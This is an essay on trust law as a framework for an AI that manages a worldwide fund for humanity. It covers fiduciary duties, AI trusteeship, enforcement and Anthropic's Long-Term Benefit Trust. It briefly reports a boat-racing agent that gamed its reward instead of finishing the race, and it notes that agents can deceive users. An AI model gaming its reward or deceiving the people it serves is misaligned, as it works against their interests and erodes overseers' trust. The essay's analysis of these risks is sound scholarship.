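# Trust law as a model for an AI that manages resources for humanity

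## What a trust is and what it asks of a trustee

In a trust, one party, the trustee, holds and manages property and must use it for the benefit of others or for a set purpose. Families use trusts to provide for children, employers use them to pay pensions, and charities use them to keep endowments. Over several centuries, courts and legislatures have worked out in some detail what trustees owe to the people they hold property for. That makes trust law an obvious place to look for terms if AI systems come to manage resources on behalf of humanity. Below, "AI trustee" means an AI system with the power to decide how to manage resources meant for people, whether or not a court would call it a trustee.

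### A fund for a daughter, then for her children

Suppose a parent dies and leaves $1 million. The will directs a bank to hold and invest the money, pay the income to the parent's daughter for life, and give the capital to the grandchildren after she dies. The parent, who supplied the property and set the terms, is the settlor. The bank is the trustee, and it holds the property for the daughter and the grandchildren. They are the beneficiaries, and they can ask a court to enforce the trust.

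The arrangement splits ownership in two. The bank has legal control. Its name is on the share register, it can sell the shares and buy others, and buyers deal only with the bank. The family is entitled to the benefit of the property. The United Kingdom's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which brought an international convention on trusts into British law, describes the assets as "a separate fund" that is not part of the trustee's own estate. So if the bank fails, its creditors cannot take the $1 million.

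The trust also divides the fund's benefits over time. The daughter is the income beneficiary (in English usage, the "life tenant"), entitled to what the fund yields now. The grandchildren are remainder beneficiaries ("remaindermen"), entitled to the capital when her interest ends. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, notes in its report *Capital and Income in Trusts* that trustees of such funds must keep capital and income separate and balance the competing interests in them.

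Without inflation, bonds that pay 5% a year would give the daughter $50,000 a year and eventually leave the grandchildren $1 million to share. If the bank instead buys shares that pay a 1% dividend and grow by 4% a year, the daughter starts with $10,000 a year, and after thirty years the grandchildren share about $3.2 million. Both portfolios return 5%, but choosing between them, which looks like a purely technical decision, moves a large sum from one generation to the next. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter of an American casebook, uses almost the same will, except that the capital goes to whichever grandchildren are living when the daughter dies. Nobody can be sure who they will be until then, and some may not have been born when the bank invests.

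### What the terms can change

Most trust law applies only where the settlor has not written something else. The parent could let the bank spend capital if the daughter falls ill, or could name investments that the bank must keep. The Maine Legislature's *§105. Default and mandatory rules* is one state's version of a provision in the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted. It lets the terms of the trust override the code, with a list of exceptions. The terms cannot release the trustee from the duty to act in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes, although Maine makes some allowance for trusts that give a third party power to direct the trustee. The trust must be for the benefit of its beneficiaries. A court keeps its power to modify or end the trust, and to adjust the trustee's pay if the terms set it unreasonably high or low. The terms can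 modify some of these exceptions. For example, a parent who does not want reports sent to a young adult can name someone else to receive them, and that person must act in good faith to protect the young adult.

Some rules of trust law are fixed, even though the property was the parent's to give away. Sitkoff (2014), in *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, argues that the economically minded scholars who doubted this were mistaken, and gives two reasons for what the chapter calls the mandatory core. It protects people from signing away things they would keep if they understood the bargain. It also keeps the legal category clear, so that outsiders know what they are dealing with when they encounter a trust. Sitkoff's main American example is *McNeil v. McNeil*, in which the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed trustees' decisions even though the trust's terms put them beyond review by any court.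 The court reasoned that where nothing legally binds the trustee, there is "a trust in name only", and the supposed trustee has in effect received a gift. The English Court of Appeal had taken the same position a few years earlier in *Armitage v Nurse*, saying that there is no trust unless the beneficiaries have rights they can enforce.

This gives a first test for any document that is supposed to put an AI in charge of resources for humanity's benefit. The arrangement fails from the start, however generous its stated purpose, if nobody outside the system and the company that runs it can get a decision examined and reversed. *McNeil* was an easy case in one respect, because the offending clause was explicit. An AI trustee's terms could instead grant a valid right of review that no beneficiary is able to use.

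### Three duties, loosely worded

The law requires a fiduciary to act in another's interests rather than their own, and it holds trustees to this most strictly. Three of a trustee's duties matter most here.

The Maine Legislature's *§802. Duty of loyalty* requires a trustee to run the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If a trustee sells trust land to itself, an affected beneficiary can generally have the sale undone, unless the trust's terms allowed it or a court or that beneficiary approved it.

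The Maine Legislature's *§804. Prudent administration* requires a trustee to manage the trust as a prudent person would, using reasonable care, skill and caution and considering the trust's purposes and circumstances. The standard is objective, so a trustee who means well but is careless still breaches the duty.

If a trust has two or more beneficiaries, the Maine Legislature's *§803. Impartiality* requires the trustee to give "due regard" to their respective interests when investing, managing and paying out the trust property. Their shares need not be equal. The daughter may well receive more than any grandchild, but the bank cannot run the fund as if she were its only beneficiary.

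These instructions give little detail for someone in charge of a fortune. Several hundred pages of specific orders would not work, though a cautious settlor might prefer them, and the reasons also apply to AI.

Sitkoff starts from what economists call an agency problem. One person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to make decisions that affect the principal's welfare, but the principal can observe those decisions only imperfectly. The principal can't remove the agent's discretion by writing everything down, because nobody can foresee every contingency, and writing instructions even for the foreseeable ones would cost too much. An agent limited to following instructions also couldn't use the expertise they were appointed for.

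A case reprinted in the CALI chapter shows that a trust document may not answer a question the trustee later faces. Frederick Hemsley made a will in 1905, amended it twice and died in 1915, leaving a trust of about $3 million that paid income to a widow and daughter, with the capital to go to later generations. By 1944 the fund held tax-exempt bonds that had risen well above their face value. Selling them would lock in a gain of roughly $212,000, all of which would go to capital. The family's lawyers calculated that the widow would lose 58% of her income after tax and the daughter 46%. The trustee asked a New Jersey court what to do. The judge found no answer in the will, since Hemsley could not have had in mind the steep income taxes, the Depression and the two world wars that lay behind the question. The court therefore reasoned from the trustee's general duty to deal impartially with successive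 beneficiaries.

Watching the agent closely doesn't solve the problem either. People hire experts because they lack the expertise themselves, so they cannot tell good work from bad. Results are hard to judge by because they also depend on luck. When a house fails to sell, the owner cannot easily tell whether the estate agent was lazy, the price was too high or the market was slow. Paying for results helps only partly. In an example that Sitkoff borrows from earlier writers, an estate agent on a 5% commission could add $1,000 to the price of a house with $100 of extra effort. The effort is worth making, but the agent would collect only $50 for it and so has no reason to make it.

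Fiduciary law gives the trustee broad power to act in the moment and lets the beneficiary ask a court afterwards whether the action served the beneficiary's interests. The court in effect fills gaps in the parties' agreement by asking what they would have agreed to had they thought of the situation. A broad standard is harder to predict than a rule, but courts have reduced the uncertainty over time by building up precedents and narrower rules, such as the duties to keep adequate records and not to mix trust property with the trustee's own. The broad duties still cover whatever the narrower rules miss, so a trustee gains little by looking for loopholes.

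### Why the position of people who rely on an AI is similar

Complete instructions are similarly difficult to write in machine learning. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a contract with a reward function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is when an AI system is trained. Their example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets and never finished the race. As with contracts, designers leave gaps in reward functions largely because they cannot think of everything and being thorough takes a lot of work. Some goals also cannot be expressed in a form that current methods can train on, much as some promises cannot be written so that a court could verify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable,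 and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models, where turning complex human values into a reward function is a further obstacle.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and shared custom supply the missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that can draw on the same law and custom. Following an open-ended duty depends heavily on this ability. A banker told to "act with due regard to their interests" has a fair idea of what a judge would read into the phrase, but a system without that sense would get almost no guidance from it.

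The monitoring problem carries over too. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, points out that people who use AI assistants cannot inspect the training data, evaluations or revision process, and so cannot check for themselves that the system works in their interest. Lange places the resulting duties on the developer, who controls all of these, and says the duties are open-ended because that control is broad. On Lange's account, the developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, either openly or through the way the product is presented. Broad control is not enough, since employers have considerable discretion over employees without being their fiduciaries. A document appointing an AI trustee would presumably state such an undertaking explicitly. The beneficiaries would also be worse placed than Lange's users, who can stop using the product. Sitkoff says trust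 law is stricter than company law partly because shareholders can sell their shares, while the beneficiary of a family trust usually cannot leave. People whose share of the world's resources was held in a single fund would be in the same position as that beneficiary, which is a reason to start from the strict version of the duties.

The gap in skill is already wide in places. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. He found the proof while working with Claude, the company's AI model. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts its length at more than 250,000 pages, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks established within about a day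 that it is correct. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set priorities and decide what to deploy. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund has credited Claude with saving its staff 213,000 hours of work, though *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* (Nordseth, 2026) reports that the fund now regrets giving the testimonial. Nobody has a similar mechanical check for whether to spend a fund or save it.

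Deterrence does not carry over to AI so well. Sitkoff regards it as central to fiduciary duty, because trustees behave when they may have to pay damages if they do not. An AI system has no savings to lose, and it may not have interests of its own to put first. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that legal scholars have firmly rejected the idea that AI agents act out of self-interest, but adds that such agents can still deceive users and fail to serve them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest how both can be true. In principle a system shares its designer's goal, but once its actual reward differs from what people want, it will pursue that reward at their expense, much as a disloyal agent would. The duty of loyalty is therefore still useful as a description of how the system should behave. But the threat of damages would have to fall on the people and companies behind the system, or something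 else would have to keep it loyal.

### The example fund

The remaining worked examples use an invented fund that holds $100 trillion for 8 billion people and earns 5% a year after inflation, unless an example states another rate. The yearly return is $5 trillion, or $625 per person, and paying out exactly that much preserves the capital. Dividing up the capital today would give everyone alive $12,500 once and leave nothing for anyone born later. People alive now are roughly in the daughter's position and later generations are in the grandchildren's, except that there is no last generation to whom the trustee can finally hand the money.

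The next sections cover the decisions in the order someone drafting or evaluating terms for such a fund would face them. The first is whether to use a trust at all, and whether an AI could be its trustee.

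## Deciding whether a trust is the right form and whether an AI can be the trustee

Anyone planning the example fund can choose from at least four legal models for an AI that acts on people's behalf. It could be their agent, trustee or guardian, or something like a public official.

| Form | Who directs it | How its power ends | What it assumes about the people served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The principal, at any time | The principal withdraws it | They can decide and supervise |
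| Trust | Normally nobody; the trustee follows the terms | As the terms or a court provide | Someone else should manage this property for them |
| Guardianship | The law and the supervising court | The ward becomes capable, or a court ends it | They cannot decide for themselves |
| Public office | Legislation and senior officials | Election, dismissal or the end of a term | They are members of a political community |

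### What speaks for each form

Agency leaves the most control with the people served. *Governing AI Agents* treats the principal's control through instructions as central to the legal relationship. Agency suits an assistant that books one person's travel or invests one person's savings. It works badly for a common fund, because eight billion principals won't give consistent instructions and people not yet born can't give any. If everyone alive could withdraw their share, they could empty the fund before later generations received anything.

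Instructions also leave gaps. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two legal models of loyalty. In the obedience model, the fiduciary does what the beneficiary says, while in the best-interests model it has more discretion but must use it for the beneficiary. The paper gives the example of an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident. A trustee works under something close to the best-interests model. The beneficiaries can't order it to spend the capital, which protects later beneficiaries, but they also lose day-to-day control and have to rely on enforcing the trust's terms.

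Guardianship is meant for people who can't make their own decisions, and having less skill than an AI doesn't put people in that position. A patient who knows little about surgery can still refuse an operation. Guardianship wouldn't require people to understand or supervise a far more capable AI, but a guardian may control much of a ward's life, whereas a trustee controls only the trust property. Guardianship of whole populations also faces a political objection, because it treats them as unable to govern themselves.

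Dividing $5 trillion a year among everyone looks a lot like setting a government budget, which is the case for making the role a public office. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, value democratic lawmaking partly because the public can take part in it and decision-makers often have to give reasons. But there is no world electorate to hold such an official to account, and future people couldn't vote in one. A legislature could also redirect the money to whatever the present majority wanted.

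A trust is therefore the best starting point for the capital. It protects property for people who cannot yet speak for themselves, and it does not treat everyone else as incapable. The arrangement can still include features of the other forms. The terms could require published reasons for decisions, as public law often does. Once a person receives their $625 for the year, an AI assistant acting as their agent could help them spend it.

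### Three uses of trust law

Choosing a trust leaves the AI's legal position open. Trust law could bind the AI itself, so that a court could treat it as the trustee. Trust law could instead bind the people or companies who run the AI. Or engineers could use trust law as a template for an AI that behaves as a good trustee should, whatever its legal status.

Kolt and colleagues similarly distinguish regulating the companies that build and use AI from what they call legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. A system could be designed to follow a rule even where the rule does not legally apply to it. Legislatures could also change the law so that the rule did apply, but Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems are not currently legal actors.

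### Could an AI be the trustee in law?

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked in 1992 what the law should require before an AI could serve as a trustee. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning*, an essay in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, describes his two main worries as responsibility and judgment. Suppose a trust's terms require the trustee to buy government bonds, and the government then collapses. A competent trustee would depart from the terms. More detailed instructions could not cover every such event, and an AI could call in a human only if it noticed that something important had changed. Or suppose one beneficiary unexpectedly needs money early, and paying it out would reduce what the fund earns for the others. The trustee then has to weigh interests that have no common measure.

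Brown (2025) argues in *AI and trusteeship* that trusteeship requires legal personality, a conscience and human judgment. On this view, AI can do "operational" work such as keeping records and calculating each beneficiary's entitlement, but people must make the discretionary decisions.

Brown is answering scholars who are more open to the idea. By Brown's account, Anselmo Reyes thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee of trusts that people set up deliberately. It would be cheaper and more consistent than a human, and human protectors (people outside the trusteeship with powers such as a veto) would assist it. Aleksei Gudkov compares AI to a "quasi-person" that could enter a fiduciary relationship if a human chose to create one. Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* proposes AI systems as independent company directors with adapted duties of care and loyalty. They would serve alongside human directors,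 partly because Li accepts that AI systems lack social capital and struggle with complex ethical dilemmas.

#### The claims about ability

Some of Brown's objections concern what AI can do, and those quickly became outdated. One relies on *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (Brown spells it "Dukar"), an English case about a company that owned a hotel worth some £3 million. One heir was entitled to 46/80 of the trust's shares, or 57.5%, and asked for the shares themselves. The court refused because a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority stake. If, for illustration, the controlling stake would sell for £2 million and the rest for £1 million, the heir would get two-thirds of the value. Selling all the shares together for £3 million and dividing the cash would give the heir £1.725 million and the other beneficiaries £1.275 million, which are the correct proportions.

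Brown describes such decisions as "beyond AI's current capabilities", but supports this with case law on human trustees rather than tests of AI systems. The claim does not hold in late 2026. The case calls for a valuation and some brief reasoning about equal treatment, which models that carry out research tasks lasting days can easily do. Brown also worries that an AI would always accept the highest bid for trust property, although the court in *Buttle v Saunders* recognised that trustees may sometimes have good reason to refuse it. A program that only maximises price would make that mistake, but a general-purpose model given the settlor's wishes and details of the bidder's financial troubles can take both into account. Brown's further example, an AI that recommends a company without mentioning that the trustee owns shares in it, is largely a problem of information, because the system can't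 flag a shareholding it has no record of.

Kolt and colleagues are more cautious. They wrote in 2026 that AI systems cannot yet effectively make some of the complex normative judgments involved in legal reasoning. They also noted that most evaluations measure how well a system performs legal tasks, while few measure whether it follows the law while doing other tasks. I expect the second gap to matter more for a trustee, which has to apply the rule about equal treatment without prompting, for decades, even when the rule conflicts with another goal. Tests of how loyally AI agents behave are better evidence of whether a system would do this than a correct answer about the hotel.

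#### The claims about conscience and personality

Brown argues that human conscience is built into trust law "no matter how advanced AI becomes". Li draws the opposite lesson from Eugene Volokh's argument that society needs compassionate judgment rather than compassionate judges. On that view, an AI's suitability depends on whether it can achieve what the law requires of a trustee. The duty of prudence supports Li, because its standard is objective. Good faith is harder to reconcile with Li's view, because it partly concerns motive and the trust's terms cannot waive it. Drafters would have to define it in terms of conduct, for instance by forbidding the system to conceal material facts or to use its powers for purposes outside the trust.

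Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as owning property, making contracts, and suing or being sued. It doesn't require a human body or mind, which is why a bank can be a trustee. Brown is right that AI systems lack it today. *Governing AI Agents* cites an influential American restatement of agency law from 2006, which treats computer programs as instruments of their users that can't be agents. But the restatement qualifies this with "at present", and scholars disagree about whether it is right. Some think agency is a matter of degree, and that the case for applying it gets stronger as systems become more autonomous.

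A legislature could give AI legal personhood. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could do this, as it once did for business firms, but that it would be desirable only if AI created more value as a manager than as a tool. Chesterman, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, agrees that most legal systems could do this but does not think the usual arguments show that they should.

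Politicians disagree about whether AI should have legal personhood. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations", while legislators in several American states have moved to prohibit AI personhood. It also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool under human control. Brakel opposes personhood and warns that AI systems could copy themselves in huge numbers. That is most troubling if personhood brings votes or free speech, which a trustee would not need. But even with a limited form of personhood, as Brakel also warns, a company could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the company would not take itself, and leave it to fail.

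Rhee (2026) argues in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nobody and nothing should run a firm unless the law can subject it to duties and hold it to account. Rhee's proposed safeguards include contracts that impose fiduciary duties, owner approval for specific matters, monitoring and a power of removal. *From Deep Blue to Deep Learning* adds that people can modify an AI that misbehaves, isolate it from networks or delete it, which are sanctions with no close human equivalent.

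Those measures could stop a bad trustee, but they would not restore lost money. A 1% loss on the example fund is $1 trillion, more than any single insurer or human trustee could plausibly pay, so compensation is a weak remedy at this scale whoever the trustee is. Making the AI a legal person would let it be registered as the owner of the fund's shares, but it would not solve that problem and might make it harder to hold the company behind the AI liable. It seems better for the legal trustee to be an institution that a court can question, restrain and replace, even if an AI makes most of the decisions.

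### Duties on the people and companies who run it

This second use of trust law needs no new kind of legal person. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that courts could already impose fiduciary duties on the deployer, the business that puts an AI system in front of users. Whether a court should do so depends on how the business markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. A system's conversations with users could therefore create a duty for its deployer, and standard terms of service should not be able to disclaim that duty. Erickson (2026) likewise suggests in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy conversational agents, but says that no fiduciary duty currently extends to the agents themselves.

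Lange sets out four duties that developers owe to users, and each has a counterpart for a company supplying an AI trustee:

- Loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests ahead of the user's. It must remove a conflict of interest if it can, and otherwise keep the conflict from affecting its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity. A conflicted decision is a breach even if it turns out well.
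- Care includes a duty to find out. A developer that could detect a growing pattern of harm but does not look is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm.
- Good faith limits the reasons for which a developer may revise the system. Lange wants developers to keep a record of those reasons for later review.
- Candour requires notice of material changes before they take effect.

If an AI model is the trustee of a fund, a company that updates the model may in effect replace the trustee, even though the name on the documents stays the same. On Lange's account, the duties fall on whoever has control, so if one company trains the model and another decides when to intervene, each is responsible for what it controls.

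#### Delegation by a human trustee

A human or corporate trustee could also remain in office and delegate work to an AI. In the United States, the main rules for this are in the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law on trust investment that most states have adopted. Palkowski explains in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* that section 9 of the Act requires the trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution at three stages.

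1. The trustee selects the agent. For an AI, this means examining its track record, data sources, risk controls and possible conflicts of interest, as well as the company that supplies it.
2. The trustee sets the scope and terms. These might specify which assets the AI can buy, how much risk it can take and how much cash it must keep available. The trustee should keep control of major decisions, such as a change in the fund's objectives.
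3. The trustee reviews the agent's work periodically. Besides checking returns, this means testing whether the AI has kept within its limits and looking again whenever the supplier changes the model.

The Act does not define "agent", and Palkowski concludes that an AI can probably be one if the trustee supervises it properly. Brown reaches a stricter conclusion for England, where the law assumes that a delegate is a legal person. Even in America, Palkowski notes, trustees should not delegate core discretionary decisions, especially those about who receives money. An AI could therefore invest the $100 trillion under this model, but the human trustee would still have to decide how to distribute the $5 trillion yearly return.

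Delegating to an AI agent can also leave a gap in accountability. In one Pennsylvania case that Palkowski cites, the court said that a trustee who properly selects, instructs and reviews an investment agent is not responsible for the agent's decisions. The Act balances this by requiring the agent to use reasonable care. If the agent is an AI with no legal personality, the trustee might have a defence and the beneficiary might have no agent to sue. The terms should therefore name a company or institution that accepts the agent's liability.

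Supervision gets harder as the AI improves. Palkowski warns that opaque systems may make it difficult for trustees to show that they chose prudently, and a trustee who cannot follow the AI's reasoning will also struggle with the periodic review. Supervision would have become a formality if the records showed that the trustee approved every recommendation and could not explain the large ones, or had no way to run the fund with the system switched off.

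### Trust law as a design template

The third use addresses the AI's behaviour directly. Benthall and Shekman offer a six-step procedure for designing or auditing an AI that helps its operator meet fiduciary duties. They think the procedure may be necessary for legal compliance but is never sufficient.

The designer first establishes the context, including the system's purpose and the rules that apply. For the example fund, the purpose would be only to manage and distribute the fund's property. Second, the designer identifies the principals, the people whose interests count, and decides whether some take priority. Third, the designer assesses those interests. Behaviour is an unreliable guide to them because people often act against their own interests and many different goals can explain the same choices. The law sometimes supplies a standard instead. For example, prudent-investor rules let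 a trustee focus on risk-adjusted returns without asking each beneficiary about their investment preferences.

The third step also includes choosing how much to discount future benefits. This choice strongly affects how much later generations receive, though a designer might treat it as a technical setting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 30 years away counts for about 40% of the same benefit today, and one 100 years away for about 5%.

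The fourth step combines the interests of different principals. The fifth checks that the system is loyal to those combined interests, and the sixth checks that it meets the standard of care for its context, including protection against known kinds of AI error.

Combining people's interests is the hardest part. Benthall and Shekman cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. Any such rule either lets one voter dictate the result, restricts the outcome to two options, or sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose the fund asks everyone to rank cash payments, medical research and reinvestment, and chooses the option with the most first-place votes. Someone who prefers research but expects it to lose has a reason to rank their second choice first.

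Approval voting, in which people say yes or no to each option, is less open to this kind of manipulation. The system could also leave some options unranked. It could reject a plan that is worse for everyone without ranking a plan that favours people now against one that favours people later. That avoids building a contestable moral judgment into the software, but someone still has to choose between the two plans. The duty of impartiality helps only in part because, as Benthall and Shekman describe it, it rules out favouritism and self-interest but lets the fiduciary decide how much weight each group should get.

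Most writing on AI as a fiduciary deals with settings where a contract, a share register or a trust deed usually shows whose interests count. Erickson and Marks write about AI systems and their users, Li and Rhee about companies, and Brown and Palkowski about ordinary trusts. Lange analyzes the relationship between a developer and an individual user and leaves conflicts between users for later work. A fund for humanity has no such record, so its terms have to define the beneficiaries, including people who do not exist yet.

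## Naming the beneficiaries and who can enforce the trust

The terms must also specify who can take the trustee to court. In trust law this depends closely on who the beneficiaries are, because a private trust is normally void if no beneficiary can sue.

The leading case is *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. Ann Cracherode left the remainder of her estate to the bishop on trust, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of, and her relatives challenged the gift. In 1804 the judge, Sir William Grant, ruled that the trust failed: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." No particular person had a right to any of the money, and benevolence and liberality cover so much that a court could hardly ever find that the bishop had strayed from them. This was a problem even though nobody accused him of dishonesty and he claimed nothing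 for himself. Lord Eldon upheld the decision a year later, and the money went to the relatives.

Lawyers call this the beneficiary principle. *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) argues that the principle was a way to make sure somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and never a unified theory of human flourishing. If so, naming beneficiaries is not enough. Suppose the example fund names all 8 billion people, and the trustee wrongly pays $1 trillion to the company that built it. Each beneficiary loses $125. The daughter in the family trust would hire a lawyer to protect her $50,000 a year, but hardly anyone would hire one over $125, even if they noticed the loss.

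### Charities and the attorney general

A charitable trust needs no named beneficiaries. If its trustees misuse the money, the attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, can sue on the public's behalf. Many American states also let the settlor, the person who created the trust, sue. Members of the public who merely hope to benefit generally cannot sue. In England, the Charity Commission does most of the routine supervision.

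This could suit any part of the fund that pays for medical research, but equal cash payments might not count as charity. In *Shenandoah Valley National Bank v. Taylor* (1951), a Virginia man's will left money to pay equal sums to every child in the first three grades of a local school, just before Christmas and Easter. It said the money was for the children's education, but Virginia's highest court held that the gift was not charitable, because nothing controlled how the children spent the money and they did not have to be poor. A yearly payment of $625 to everyone, rich or poor, looks much the same.

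General words are risky too. In 1944 the House of Lords struck down a gift to "charitable or benevolent" causes because the "or" allowed spending on benevolent causes that were not charitable. A fund for "the benefit of humanity" is open to the same objection.

An attorney general also has limited staff and answers to the voters of one state. If Delaware law governed the fund, the only public enforcer for 8 billion people would be an attorney general elected by a state of about a million.

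OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, has faced both kinds of challenge. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined its plan to restructure and let it go ahead in October 2025, after negotiating conditions. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had already sued, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken the $38 million he donated and used it to build a for-profit business. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust. Before considering whether a trust had been breached, the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created one, a dispute that a written trust deed would avoid.

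The court did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), the nine jurors heard three weeks of testimony and took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim, and he filed in August 2024. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until a Microsoft investment in 2023 removed the cap on profits. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims in May 2026. Musk's lawyer said he planned to appeal, but Goldman notes that the judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was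 a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.

Time limits could defeat claims against an AI trustee even more easily. Beneficiaries might take many years to understand what a decision had done to them, and someone born in 2060 cannot sue within three years over a decision made in 2030. English law already deals with part of this problem through the Limitation Act 1980, under which the limitation period for a beneficiary with a future interest does not start until that interest comes into possession. The fund's terms could copy that rule and, for everyone else, start the period only when the trustee has clearly disclosed the facts. The trustee, and any institution standing behind it, would then have to keep good records and face old claims for decades.

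### Purposes with an appointed enforcer

Some legal systems also allow trusts for purposes that are not charitable, such as looking after a pet or holding shares in a family business. The trust's terms or a court can then appoint an enforcer, a person with the right to take the trustee to court. The Cayman Islands go further than most by allowing trusts for named people in which only the enforcer has the right to sue. These are called STAR trusts and date from 1997.

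A protector may hold other powers, such as a veto over large payments, but have no duty to sue. Drafters who want a protector to enforce the trust should give that person both the right and the duty to sue, and consider who appoints them. Legal Theory Blog's *Leow on Express Trusts and Public Policy* (2026) presents Rachel Leow's work on settlors who keep substantial control of a trust, sometimes by acting as protectors. Courts and scholars have considered several grounds for striking down such arrangements, including that the trust is a sham. A company that set up the fund, supplied its AI trustee and then made itself protector would invite the same challenge.

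Crawford objects to purpose trusts more broadly, arguing that as trust law has moved from protecting beneficiaries towards carrying out settlors' wishes, it has displaced the people who held rights and left trustees with more discretion. Crawford's examples include trusts for animals, for cryopreserved remains and, as an extreme case, for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions. Crawford would rename purpose trusts and subject them to stricter fiduciary duties, more oversight, time limits and caps on the resources they can tie up. A $100 trillion purpose trust with no end date would be hard to reconcile with the time limits and caps. The objection is strongest when almost any decision could fit the purpose, as with "the benefit of humanity". An enforcer could at least measure progress towards a purpose such as vaccinating every child against measles.

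### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic already has a purpose trust that refers to humanity. Its trustees are human, and it holds votes in the company but no money to distribute. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust as the company's outside lawyers, described it in 2023 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The five trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company.

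The trustees' main power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. In 2023 these shares let them elect one of five directors, a number that rises in stages to three. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They can request information from the company, but it can refuse on some grounds, such as customer confidentiality.

Morley and colleagues write that the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. They mention no one who can enforce it on the public's behalf. Stockholders have an obvious reason to sue if the trustees sacrifice profit for the mission, but much less reason if the trustees do the opposite.

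The trust's terms could change in three ways. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the directors, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees, though the required supermajority would grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this third route a kind of failsafe against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found some protection in an earlier version of the company's charter, which required 75% of the board to approve charter changes affecting the trust, but this would not have stopped changes made through the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's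 corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the September 2026 charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and presumed that any such power was in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

Later that month Anthropic filed the prospectus for its public share offering, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to the prospectus, the trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share held by their joint company. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the trust's own share has no expiry date. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees cannot manage the company from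 day to day or set its strategy.

Even the trust's power over directors is limited. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic上市在即*, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that one of the trust's four directors has "designated" status. If the trustees choose that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. So the trust has real power over the board, but the people best placed to check that power are all insiders or investors.

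### Speaking for people not yet born

If the example fund's beneficiaries include future people, somebody has to go to court on their behalf. Courts have two established ways to arrange this in family trusts.

A court can appoint a guardian ad litem, usually a lawyer, to represent the unborn in a particular case. If the daughter asked the court to let her spend some of the capital, the guardian would study the proposal and argue on behalf of any grandchildren not yet born.

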